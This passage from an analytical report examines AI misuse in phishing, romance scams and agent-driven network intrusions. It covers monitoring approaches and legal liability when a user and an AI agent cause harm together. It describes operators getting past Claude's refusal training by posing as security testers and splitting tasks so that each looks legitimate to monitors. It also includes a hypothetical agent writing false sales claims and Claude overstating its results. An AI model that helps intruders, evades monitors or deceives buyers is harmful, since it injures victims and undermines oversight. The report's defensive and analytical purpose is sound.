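| AI, with a person able to make corrections | 56% |

The trial had about 25 people in each group, too few to detect modest differences between the last three methods. The experts also wrote one email with broad appeal to researchers instead of tailoring one to each recipient, so the trial did not compare AI with the best that people can do.

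The preprint of this study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), estimates what the emails cost and earn. It assumes that a successful fraud brings in $136 and, in its middle scenario, that 2.35% of clicks lead to one. An email then earns about $1.70 on average, whether an expert or the AI wrote it. At the average Russian wage, the expert's half hour of work costs about $2.75, so the expert's email loses money. The AI's email makes a profit because it costs only about 14 cents, including a minute of human time.

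These figures rest on weak assumptions. The 2.35% comes from legitimate marketing, and the calculation leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money. Building the tool also costs an estimated $16,120, so in the middle scenario the scammer must target about 10,000 people before making a profit. If only 0.6% of clicks lead to a payment, the number rises to about 54,000.

People outperformed AI more clearly in a much larger experiment. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its security training. Their program, which used open-weight models on the researchers' own computers, searched the web for each email address, wrote a profile of the person and composed an email.

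| Type of email | Emails delivered | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Personalised by a model | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that having a model personalise emails almost tripled the click rate. The real effect is probably smaller, because personalised emails went only to people with information online, while most generic emails went to people without it. In small control groups of people with information online, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on a generic email.

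A security researcher spent seven minutes writing each of the 100 personalised emails by hand, or nearly half an hour of skilled work per click. The program's emails were less convincing, but sending all of them cost about $150, or 45 cents per click. The university had told staff to expect a phishing exercise, which probably lowered the click rates. It had also let the emails through its spam filter, which raised them.

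The targets with the longest profiles were the least likely to click on a personalised email. They may have been more alert, but the models also used slightly less of a long profile in the email.

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at which details matter. The researchers showed 180 American workers AI-written emails with four levels of personal detail, from the name of the workplace to a coworker and a shared project. The participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing. With each extra level, the odds that someone said they would click rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. Details that matched the person's job made an email more believable, while wrong or vague ones made it look suspicious. However, people's survey answers may differ from what they do with a full inbox.

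None of these emails needed to contain anything obviously harmful. According to the 2024 preprint, a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions.

### An experiment in building trust

A romance scam depends on a relationship that takes time to build. Gressel and colleagues had participants exchange WhatsApp messages for seven days with two partners, both presented as human. One was an AI agent that mainly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It added typing errors and delays, kept summaries of earlier days and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. Both partners followed plans based on scammers' manuals, but kept the relationship platonic.

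On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, 46% installed it when the AI asked and 18% when the human asked. Participants also reported trusting the AI more, with one describing it as "a very good listener", and sent it most of their messages.

The AI's advantage amounts to about ten people complying instead of four. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers, and the two partners recommended different apps. Participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the study does not show whether the AI could have held a stranger's attention. Installing a free app is also much less risky than sending someone your savings.

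Even so, the result shows that a model from early 2025 could keep up a convincing friendship for a week, and newer models can probably do so for longer. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, but it also suggests there were clues. A specific warning at the right time might help people notice them.

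### How much fraud involves AI

The latest official American figures, published in April 2026, cover complaints made to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) puts total reported losses from internet crime at nearly $21 billion. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* attributes more than $17.7 billion of that to fraud. Most of this money went to scams that nobody had connected with AI.

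The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) is the first to report on AI separately. It lists 22,364 complaints related to AI, about 2% of the total. The table compares the losses from these complaints with all reported losses. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a company's payment.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
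|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | Nearly $21 billion | $893 million | About 4% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | About 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | $30 million | About 1% |

PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* explains that analysts counted a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentioned AI. The true figure is almost certainly higher. Someone who got a fluent email from a fake supplier would rarely know whether a model had written it, which may explain the low share for business email compromise. GTG-15001's users would not have mentioned AI if they still believed their matches were human.

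The $893 million is the total of losses that victims associated with AI, and it does not show how much of that money scammers took because of AI. A victim might mention AI because the scammer was selling a fake AI trading program, or because they wrongly suspected a bot. Even when scammers did use a model, they might have taken the same money without it.

Many victims also never file a complaint. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that true losses in 2025 were $148.2 billion, about seven times the reported total, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation's estimate for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's figure, so it seems to account for victims who did not report a crime but not for those who reported one without noticing that AI was involved.

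The types of scam in the OpenAI cases cause large losses with or without AI. IC3 recorded $929 million in losses to confidence and romance scams in 2025. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the FBI estimates losses to recovery scams like False Witness at $1.4 billion, from more than 10,500 complaints.

### Who can interrupt a scam

An AI developer is only one of the companies that a scam depends on. Each sees a different part of the scheme.

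| Who can act | What they can see | What they can stop | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom companies | Large numbers of similar texts or calls | First contact | Scammers can use ads or messaging apps instead |
| Advertising and messaging platforms | Ads, linked accounts and users' reports | First contact and trust building | New accounts replace banned ones, and some messages are encrypted |
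| App stores | An app's code, behaviour and reviews | Distribution and in-app payments | An app can behave differently after approval |
| AI developers | Text that passes through their models | Writing, translation and automated chat | The text may look innocent, and other models exist |
| Banks and payment companies | Who pays whom, how much and how often | Payment and cashing out | The victim usually approves the payment |

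Telecom companies can act before the victim has lost anything. The Cambodian investment scam, for example, depended on bulk texts to American numbers, and blocking most of them would have forced the scammers to find another way to reach people. A small extra cost per contact matters more once AI has made the rest of the scam cheap. An extra 50 cents per target would raise the break-even rate of the $20 scam only from 1% to 1.025%, but it would double the rate for the 50-cent scam, from 0.025% to 0.05%.

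Email providers can filter messages in a similar way. In the 2024 preprint, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught about 97% of phishing emails and flagged no legitimate ones. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so its actual false positive rate could have been 10% or more. An email provider could not use a filter that blocked that much ordinary mail.

App stores could have stopped GTG-15001's whole network, because users had to install one of its apps first. According to Anthropic, the studio prepared for this by hiding some features while the stores reviewed its apps, including a way to send payments to outside companies, and by disguising the similarities between the apps. Stores could test apps again after approval and look for groups of apps that share servers. Anthropic gave Apple and Google details that could help them find the remaining apps.

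An AI developer's main advantage is that scammers may use the same model for several parts of their business. OpenAI could see Date Bait's ads, messages and lists of victims, while a bank would have seen a series of payments from apparently willing customers. Sharing a victim list with the police or a payment company could help stop further payments.

Banks can question or delay an unusually large payment to a new recipient, and freeze an account that receives money from many victims, without having to decide whether AI wrote the messages. Stopping half of victims' payments would halve the average gain per target and so double the break-even rate, however cheap the messages were. These checks also delay some honest customers' payments, and some victims will insist on paying because they trust the scammer more than the bank. The confidentiality agreements in False Witness could make a victim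 even less willing to answer a bank's questions.

Cryptocurrency weakens this control, because a transfer is hard to reverse and need not pass through a bank. According to CU Times, complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.3 billion in losses in 2025, more than half of the total. Losses through cryptocurrency kiosks, which turn cash into digital currency, rose from $246 million to $389 million in a year. The best remaining opportunities to stop these payments are when the victim withdraws the cash or buys the currency. Kiosk operators could limit first-time purchases or hold them for a day.

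Potential victims can use AI as well. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. The estimate covers only the uses OpenAI could recognise, and a scammer's request may affect hundreds of people, while a check usually protects only the person who makes it. Still, a model gets much more useful information from a suspicious message when the recipient asks whether it is a scam than when the sender asks for help with the wording.

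BIFOLD, the Berlin AI institute where some of Czybik's colleagues work, recommends including personalised phishing attacks in staff training and assuming that some accounts will be compromised anyway. An employer can limit the damage by restricting what each account can reach, so that one mistaken click doesn't expose the whole organisation.

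## Computer intrusion by small teams directing agents

Phishing often leads to a computer intrusion, in which someone uses a stolen password or a software flaw to enter a network without permission. The intruder then has to learn how the network is laid out, find something valuable, copy it and use it. Doing this to many organisations at once used to take a team, but now a small group or even one person can direct agents that do much of the work.

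### How three operations divided the work

Anthropic describes three such operations in its September 2026 account of misuse. GTG-20006 was an espionage group whose methods and targets match those of Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-50029 was a lone French-speaking hacker with political aims. GTG-50014 was a loose set of criminals, probably affiliates of the ShinyHunters group, who stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid.

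| | GTG-20006 | GTG-50029 | GTG-50014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | More than 20 organisations targeted | 42 targets tracked, at least 14 entered | Several companies entered, and data taken from thousands of their customers |
| Data taken | Hundreds of gigabytes | An estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes | More than a terabyte from one victim alone |
| Speed | Some jobs ran on a schedule with nobody present | One person ran the campaign for a month | About three hours from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems |
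| What people did | Chose each target and revised the agents' instructions | Chose the political targets and what to publish | Set general goals, then extorted victims and sold data |

GTG-20006 used agents at every stage. The agents researched targets, set up and sent phishing messages, ran commands inside victims' networks and sorted the stolen data. Other agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware, and rewrote it until none did. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents' written instructions.

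The group read mail from at least eight organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. It also stole the software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the drone's design, its suppliers and the details of an unannounced product. To reach people connected with Ukraine, it compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi.

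The hacktivist directed agents that examined websites, reviewed code and checked findings from different models. The agents took about 140,000 records from one platform for managing political campaigns, and some of those records included users' political opinions. The hacktivist then had Claude help build a search engine that combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from older breaches. Any visitor to the site could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

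GTG-50014 was less selective. One affiliate's software searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that programmers had left in them. Once affiliates had access to a victim's systems, they often gave an agent a broad goal, such as finding customer data, without understanding those systems. In one case, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Another affiliate claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies it was extorting.

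### The decisions people kept

Anthropic cautions that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, mainly about choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives more detail about how little time these decisions can take. It describes an earlier operation against about 30 organisations, which the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The intruders succeeded against a handful of them.

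In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and using it to get in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to take. According to Anthropic's shorter summary, each hacking campaign involved perhaps four to six critical human decisions.

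People had to review Claude's work because it overstated its results, sometimes reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. Better models should reduce the need for this checking. But people keep control of target selection by choice. A spy agency wants particular secrets, so it has a reason to pick its own victims. Someone who will sell any customer data can let agents go wherever they find a way in, as GTG-50014's affiliates partly did.

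Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in the 2025 campaign. This figure depends heavily on what counts as work. At the campaign's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, so a count of actions would attribute nearly all the work to the agents even if the operation depended on five human decisions. The estimate also covers only running the attacks. According to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had to build the framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part.

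That part has since become easier. GTG-50029 used attack frameworks that anyone can download. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advises organisations on dealing with intruders who use ARTEX and similar packages. The human effort that Klein described in 2025 may therefore be work that only had to be done once and that somebody else has already done.

### Autonomy and severity

The other caveat is that an operation's autonomy does not determine its severity. According to Anthropic, autonomy mostly lowers the cost of an attack without much changing the possible gain, much as cheap messages do in fraud.

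A less autonomous operation can still pose a serious threat. Anthropic classes the hacktivist and the extortionists among its most autonomous cases. It places GTG-20006 one step lower because a person made each targeting decision. But GTG-20006 targeted defence and intelligence bodies, and what it learned about drones could help an army at war.

The amount of data stolen is not a good measure of severity either. The hacktivist took far less than GTG-50014, but the stolen data included party donors' details and children's applications to study. A company can replace a stolen password, but people cannot make their political opinions private again once they have been published. A developer that ranked cases only by autonomy or by amount of data would probably investigate some of the wrong ones first.

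### A year of banned accounts

Three operations are too few to show what is typical. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of intruders' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Many risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added them so that cases missing one factor would still be counted. For example, a beginner might accidentally get a model to produce a program that spreads between computers. Multiplying by an intent of zero would give that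 case a score of zero, but adding still gives it a substantial score. The score measures how much attention a case deserves and does not predict whether the attack would succeed.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. People asked for somewhat less help building malicious software and more help working inside networks they had already entered. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move from one computer in a victim's network to others, but they had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall.

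The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the score was only 0.27, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation. Technical skill was little better, with a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. The median account used 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues say might have indicated a mature, well-resourced operation five years earlier. A model can now supply many techniques to someone who has mastered none of them, so a beginner's list of techniques can look much like an expert's.

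GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because its agents combined the techniques into a continuous operation, and the catalogue has no entry for that.

The study includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk. They also say the number of people using AI for hacking is growing, but a rising share of risky accounts doesn't establish that.

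The scoring method may also explain part of the result. It gives some of its highest weights to work inside a victim's network, so accounts that did such work would tend to be rated high risk. Guru and colleagues tested for similar circularity by removing technical skill from the score, which barely changed the ranking, but they report no such test for work inside networks. The shift towards this work is more convincing than the exact rise in the score because it appears directly in the counts of what people asked for.

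### The dispute over the 2025 campaign

When Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002 in November 2025, many security researchers objected that they couldn't check it. Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the account contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations look for the same intruders. According to CyberScoop, he added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing products could detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others.

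Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The technology news site The Stack quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accusing the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta released open models, so it also had an interest in the argument. Anthropic stood to gain from appearing powerful and responsible, though it also had to admit that spies had used its product for attacks.

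The more useful criticism was about how much the AI had helped the attackers. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done as well. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa argued that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiency. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed that the attacks were trivial, but thought that critics who focused on this had overlooked how far the AI directed the sequence of steps, which was new.

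Klein replied to CyberScoop that the work would have taken a team of about ten people. This claim is about labour saved, so it could be true even if every technique was old. But it is an estimate, and nobody tested how a similar team would do against similar targets using scripts alone.

The success rates are also inconclusive. If "a handful" means five, GTG-1002 got into about 17% of its targets and the hacktivist got into at least 33%, but neither figure has a baseline, and the targets were very different. Even a low rate can be enough for the attacker when each extra attempt takes a few minutes of attention.

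Anthropic's September 2026 account addressed some of these complaints. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that the account included indicators of compromise and that security experts largely applauded it. However, the account gave no figures for the total amount of misuse. Anthropic says the cases are its most notable ones and not typical, but readers cannot tell whether they were selected from 50 operations or 5,000.

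More criticism could also lead companies to disclose less. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, pointed out that the public knew about these cases only because Anthropic had investigated them. Martin quotes him warning that companies will stop sharing such findings unless they have an incentive or obligation to.

### Evidence from outside the developer

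Microsoft (2026) partly confirms the GTG-20006 case. It investigated the hotel Wi-Fi campaign and linked it to Midnight Blizzard. It said the intruders used AI in "a significant portion" of the operations, but did not say how it measured that portion. Microsoft had its own data on the victims but worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, so its account isn't fully independent.

The security company ReversingLabs says it identified and classified the malicious software weeks before Anthropic published. This qualifies Anthropic's argument that automatic rewriting has shifted the burden of detection back to defenders. The rewriting may have defeated the products the group tested against but not all others. ReversingLabs sells detection products and has a reason to advertise this, but Anthropic itself says only that attackers can now outpace detection "at least in theory".

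Intruders' own records provide evidence that doesn't depend on what an AI developer chooses to publish. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a server that a Chinese-speaking intruder's agent had accidentally exposed to the internet. The agent, which ran on DeepSeek, looked for systems running a product with a known flaw and failed to break in. Without further instructions, it decided that the product wasn't worth pursuing and chose another. Those attempts failed too.

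The intruder had more success by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 concludes that the agent narrowly failed because its targets happened to have safer settings. It also says the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes. That estimate seems generous, since the agent checked only about 40 systems in its second search, and a person with a short script could also check that many quickly.

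Cisco Talos, another security research group, collected logs that intruders' AI tools had left on their machines. It found that results depended heavily on the intruder's existing skill. Novices could produce working malware but struggled to improve or repair it, while experts built far more capable systems. This finding agrees more with the evidence from cybercrime forums than with Anthropic's statement that intent, not sophistication, is now the main difference between criminals and state groups.

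Both views can be partly right. An unskilled person can now attempt operations that used to require an expert, and an expert with the same model can still do better. The logs Talos found come from people careless enough to leave them, and Anthropic's cases come from people it caught. Intruders who left no such logs and weren't caught may be more skilled and more successful than any of these.

### What stopped the operations, and how late

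Anthropic says it disrupted all three of its September cases, but it doesn't say what first revealed them or when. It doesn't credit a refusal or classifier with ending any of them. It banned accounts linked to GTG-50014 and alerted authorities, companies and victims. Banning accounts could have been only a small part of the response to the hacktivist, because the campaign used other people's stolen keys.

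These interventions came late. By the time Anthropic acted, GTG-50014 had used stolen data for extortion, and the hacktivist had built and published the searchable database. Microsoft traces the Russian group's AI-assisted phishing to February 2026 and its attacks through hotel networks to early May, and on 31 July it described the intrusions as ongoing. The group had then been active for more than five months, but Claude may have played a part for only some of that time, since Microsoft doesn't name the models.

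In the 2025 campaign, the operators got past Claude's refusal training by telling it that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Its investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, and banned accounts as they found them. Monitoring therefore limited the campaign, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

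Cisco Talos found a smaller example of the same delay. A model wrote a basic program for flooding websites with traffic and objected only once the real purpose became clear. By then, the person seemed to control nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions that could take part in an attack.

OpenAI's safeguards did better against the intruder whose server Unit 42 discovered. They stopped the company's model from helping by blocking requests. After repeated attempts, and before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI also disabled an account it linked to the campaign. But the intruder could still use DeepSeek and carry out attacks manually, and the successful intrusions needed no agent.

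### Watching the person or the agents

A developer can find the many actions that agents take more easily than the few decisions that people make. Suppose a campaign contains 5,000 agent actions and five human decisions, and a monitor samples a random 1% of them. The sample will include about 50 of the actions, but has only about a 5% chance of including any of the decisions (1 − 0.99⁵). The operator also can't hide an action from a model that has to carry it out.

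Professional security testers also have agents do many of these things, and the commands alone can't show whether the system's owner gave permission. The person's choices can be better evidence. A tester may have a list of systems that belong to one client, but few honest jobs would involve the ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers of several countries. The hacktivist's request for a search engine for looking up a political movement's members is similarly hard to explain as testing.

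In the 2025 campaign, a person named the target before Claude began work and approved the break-in before it happened. A monitor that detected either step could have acted before the victim lost anything, while one that waited for sustained activity might not act until after several attacks.

Not every operation offers this opportunity. GTG-50014's affiliates often had no list of victims to find, because they chose victims based on the credentials they came across. They also did much of their extortion and selling in chat groups and on websites that Anthropic could not see. One affiliate did use Claude to develop a shop for stolen payment cards, but the cards had already been stolen by then.

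For operations like GTG-20006, the most promising thing to monitor may be the reusable instructions that people write for their agents. These contain the person's decisions in a form the model has to read, and a monitor can check them once instead of inferring the purpose from thousands of commands. Guru and colleagues describe a complementary approach, in which Anthropic is developing signals for agents that carry out many steps or choose their next move without a person.

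Fast attacks make both approaches less effective. If an intruder can go from one stolen credential to full control in three hours, an alert that staff read the next morning comes too late for that victim. The system would have to pause the work automatically, which would also interrupt some legitimate testers. Pausing just before a break-in would be less disruptive than pausing at the first scan, because scanning is far more common and usually does less harm.

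A careful operator can still keep the decisions out of the conversation with the model. GTG-1002's framework stored the overall plan and gave Claude separate technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself. The person gave approval to the framework, which then sent Claude the next task. The developer may have only the agents' actions as evidence against an operator like this.

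## Who answers for what a user and a model do together

A user who keeps important decisions out of the conversation with a model also makes it harder for a court to assign blame. The user can say the model acted on its own, and the developer can say the user misused it. Blaming the model does not help a victim who wants compensation or a prosecutor who wants a conviction, because a model owns nothing and the law does not treat it as a person.

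### An agent that commits fraud

Suppose a dealer in refurbished laptops tells an agent to sell his 40 oldest machines by Friday, "whatever it takes", and goes to bed. The agent writes listings that falsely promise a new battery in every laptop. All 40 sell for $300 each, about $100 more than they are worth, so the buyers lose about $4,000 in total. This case raises three questions that are easy to confuse: who caused the loss, what anyone can prove about who did what, and who should pay or face punishment.

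Lawyers usually test causation by asking whether the loss would have happened but for a particular act. Nobody would have listed the laptops without the dealer's instruction, and the dealer might have written honest listings without the agent. Both were causes, and so was the developer's decision to release an agent that invents selling points. But someone can help cause a loss without being to blame for it. The company that hosted the listings was also a cause, and it may have had no reason to suspect anything.

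Proving what the dealer knew or intended is harder. The agent's log shows that the model wrote the false claim, but the log could be the same whether he never looked at the listings, read them on Tuesday and let the sales continue, or wanted false claims from the start and kept his instruction vague so that he could deny it later.

Each of these dealers should refund the buyers, since he sold the laptops and kept the money. His punishment should depend on what he knew and wanted. Whether the developer should contribute depends on other facts, such as how often its agents invent claims and what it did after finding out.

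### Gaps, crumple zones and shared control

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. A machine that learns from experience can develop behaviour that its maker did not write and its operator could not predict. Neither has the necessary control in that case, so blaming either would be unfair. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face this gap.

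Although the dealer who never looked at the listings seems to fit the description, he controlled whether to use the agent, how much freedom to give it and whether to check its work. Someone who lets an unpredictable dog off its lead can be to blame for a bite without having foreseen whom it would bite. A gap remains only if using the agent in this way was reasonable, for example because it had written thousands of accurate listings before. Even then, the law can make someone pay without blaming them, as when it requires the dealer to refund his customers.

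Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes almost the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to a complex system's failure takes the blame despite having had limited control over the system, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Accounts of the crash focused on their mistakes, although automation had left pilots with less practice at flying manually.

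A later case fits her description well. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

An employee who approves an agent's work at the end of a long day could end up in the same position. A malicious user can exploit the reverse, where blame falls on the model instead of the person. A dealer who deliberately chose vague words would want a court to accept that Matthias's gap exists.

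Other philosophers reply that people share responsibility when they share control with machines. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm argues that robots such as self-driving cars act with the people who set their goals, supervise them and can update or stop them, rather than independently. He places responsibility with those people. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for meaningful human control. A system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

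This reply deals with most of the laptop case, since the dealer set the goal and could have stopped the sales, while the developer shaped how the agent pursues goals. But the reply doesn't determine how much each should answer for, and sharing control among many people can leave each with very little. Calling the whole group responsible may not help, because a group may have no goals of its own, like Storrs-Fox's left-handed employees.

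Shares of responsibility also don't have to add up to 100%. Two people who plan a robbery together are each fully guilty, and in the same way a developer's carelessness would not make a dishonest dealer less responsible. But total compensation should not exceed the loss, so the buyers, who lost $4,000, should not recover $8,000.

### What prosecutors must prove about the user

Fraud usually requires more than a false statement. English courts have held since *Derry v Peek* (1889) that people commit fraud if they say something false while knowing it is false, not believing it, or not caring whether it is true. To prove wire fraud, American prosecutors must show an intent to defraud, which some courts infer from reckless indifference to the truth. Under the Model Penal Code's widely used definition, recklessness means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

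If the dealer never considered that the agent might lie, he was at most careless, and he owes refunds but probably did not commit fraud. If he saw the false claim on Tuesday and kept taking money, he was knowingly selling on a false claim from then on. If he wanted the lies, his vague instruction is no defence, although it makes his intention harder to prove.

A person who avoids learning the facts can still be responsible. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. A dealer who strongly suspected that the agent was lying, and turned off its reports so that he wouldn't find out, could meet this test.

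Experience with agents affects these judgements. The dealer may be surprised the first time an agent invents a battery, but by the fifth time he knows the risk. If agents improve until they almost never invent claims, however, not checking becomes more reasonable.

Complicity covers people who deliberately help with somebody else's crime. A model cannot be an accomplice or a conspirator, because the law requires a person for either role. Under American criminal law, someone who gets an innocent person, such as a child or an unwitting employee, to carry out a crime is as guilty as if they had committed it themselves. The case of a dishonest dealer who uses an AI agent is even simpler, because the agent legally counts as a tool. Criminal courts therefore do not need to decide whether a person and a model form one agent.

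### When a developer has to pay

A developer rarely wants its customers to commit crimes, so claims against it usually rest on carelessness, a defective product or misleading statements.

**Negligence** means failing to take reasonable care and causing foreseeable harm as a result. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *PL*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of that harm. Suppose a developer's agents write a million sales listings a year. A check that asks sellers to confirm factual claims would cost two cents per listing, or $20,000. Without it, one listing in 10,000 contains a false claim that costs buyers an average of $1,000, for a total of $100,000. If the check would prevent half of those losses, it saves $50,000 and the developer should have included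 it.

The calculation changes if users deliberately help cause the harm. Suppose 80% of the losses the check seemed to prevent came from sellers who would confirm a false claim anyway. The check would then save only $10,000, less than its cost. As with a refusal, the check's value depends on how the user would respond.

**Product liability** can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. Courts are still deciding whether a chatbot counts as a product or as a service that provides information. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. But product liability generally covers injury and damaged property, not purely financial loss, so it would do little for the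 laptop buyers.

**Consumer protection law** forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. It suits cases where a developer promised more safety than it delivered, because the misleading promise is itself the offence. A state can prove that an advertisement was false without dividing the blame for a later crime between the user and the model. But these laws mainly protect a company's customers. The laptop buyers never saw the developer's advertising, though they were the dealer's customers and could bring a claim against him.

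#### California's ban on blaming the model

Since 1 January 2026, *California Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts describes the rule as "narrow but targeted". It adds to a general duty of ordinary care that, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, already applied to everyone.

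The rule does not determine who pays. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability and, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws, about other people's fault. The dealer can't defend himself by saying that the agent did it, but he can argue that the developer sold him a dishonest agent. The developer can respond that the dealer told the agent to do whatever it took.

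How much victims recover then depends on how a state divides liability. Suppose a jury gives the dealer 75% of the blame and the developer 25%, and the dealer is bankrupt. If each defendant owes only its own share, the buyers collect $1,000 of the $4,000 they lost. If the defendants are jointly liable, the developer owes the full $4,000 and may never recover the dealer's share. California keeps joint liability for economic losses like these. Florida has abolished it in most negligence cases.

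Joint liability matters when a person and a model act together, because scammers are often bankrupt, abroad or anonymous, while the developer is a large company with a known address. It protects victims better, but it could make developers restrict useful agents to avoid paying for their customers' crimes.

### The Florida State University shooting

A major test of these rules concerns a mass shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, in which two people died. The accused, a student, has pleaded not guilty to murder and attempted murder, according to PBS. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in May 2026. Her lawyers allege that the gunman used ChatGPT as his "co-conspirator", as News From The States reports, and that OpenAI was negligent in building a product that did not push back harder.

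An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers available "broadly across public sources on the internet" and had not encouraged illegal activity (Fortune, 2026). *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (Reason magazine, 2026) similarly argues that the gunman could easily have found all of the information elsewhere.

This is the uplift argument in legal form. If the gunman would have done the same with a search engine, ChatGPT's answers were not a but-for cause of the deaths. But the widow also argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT so that someone would learn that police might need to investigate. The availability of the same facts elsewhere doesn't rebut that argument, because separate searches for each fact would not have given one company the whole conversation.

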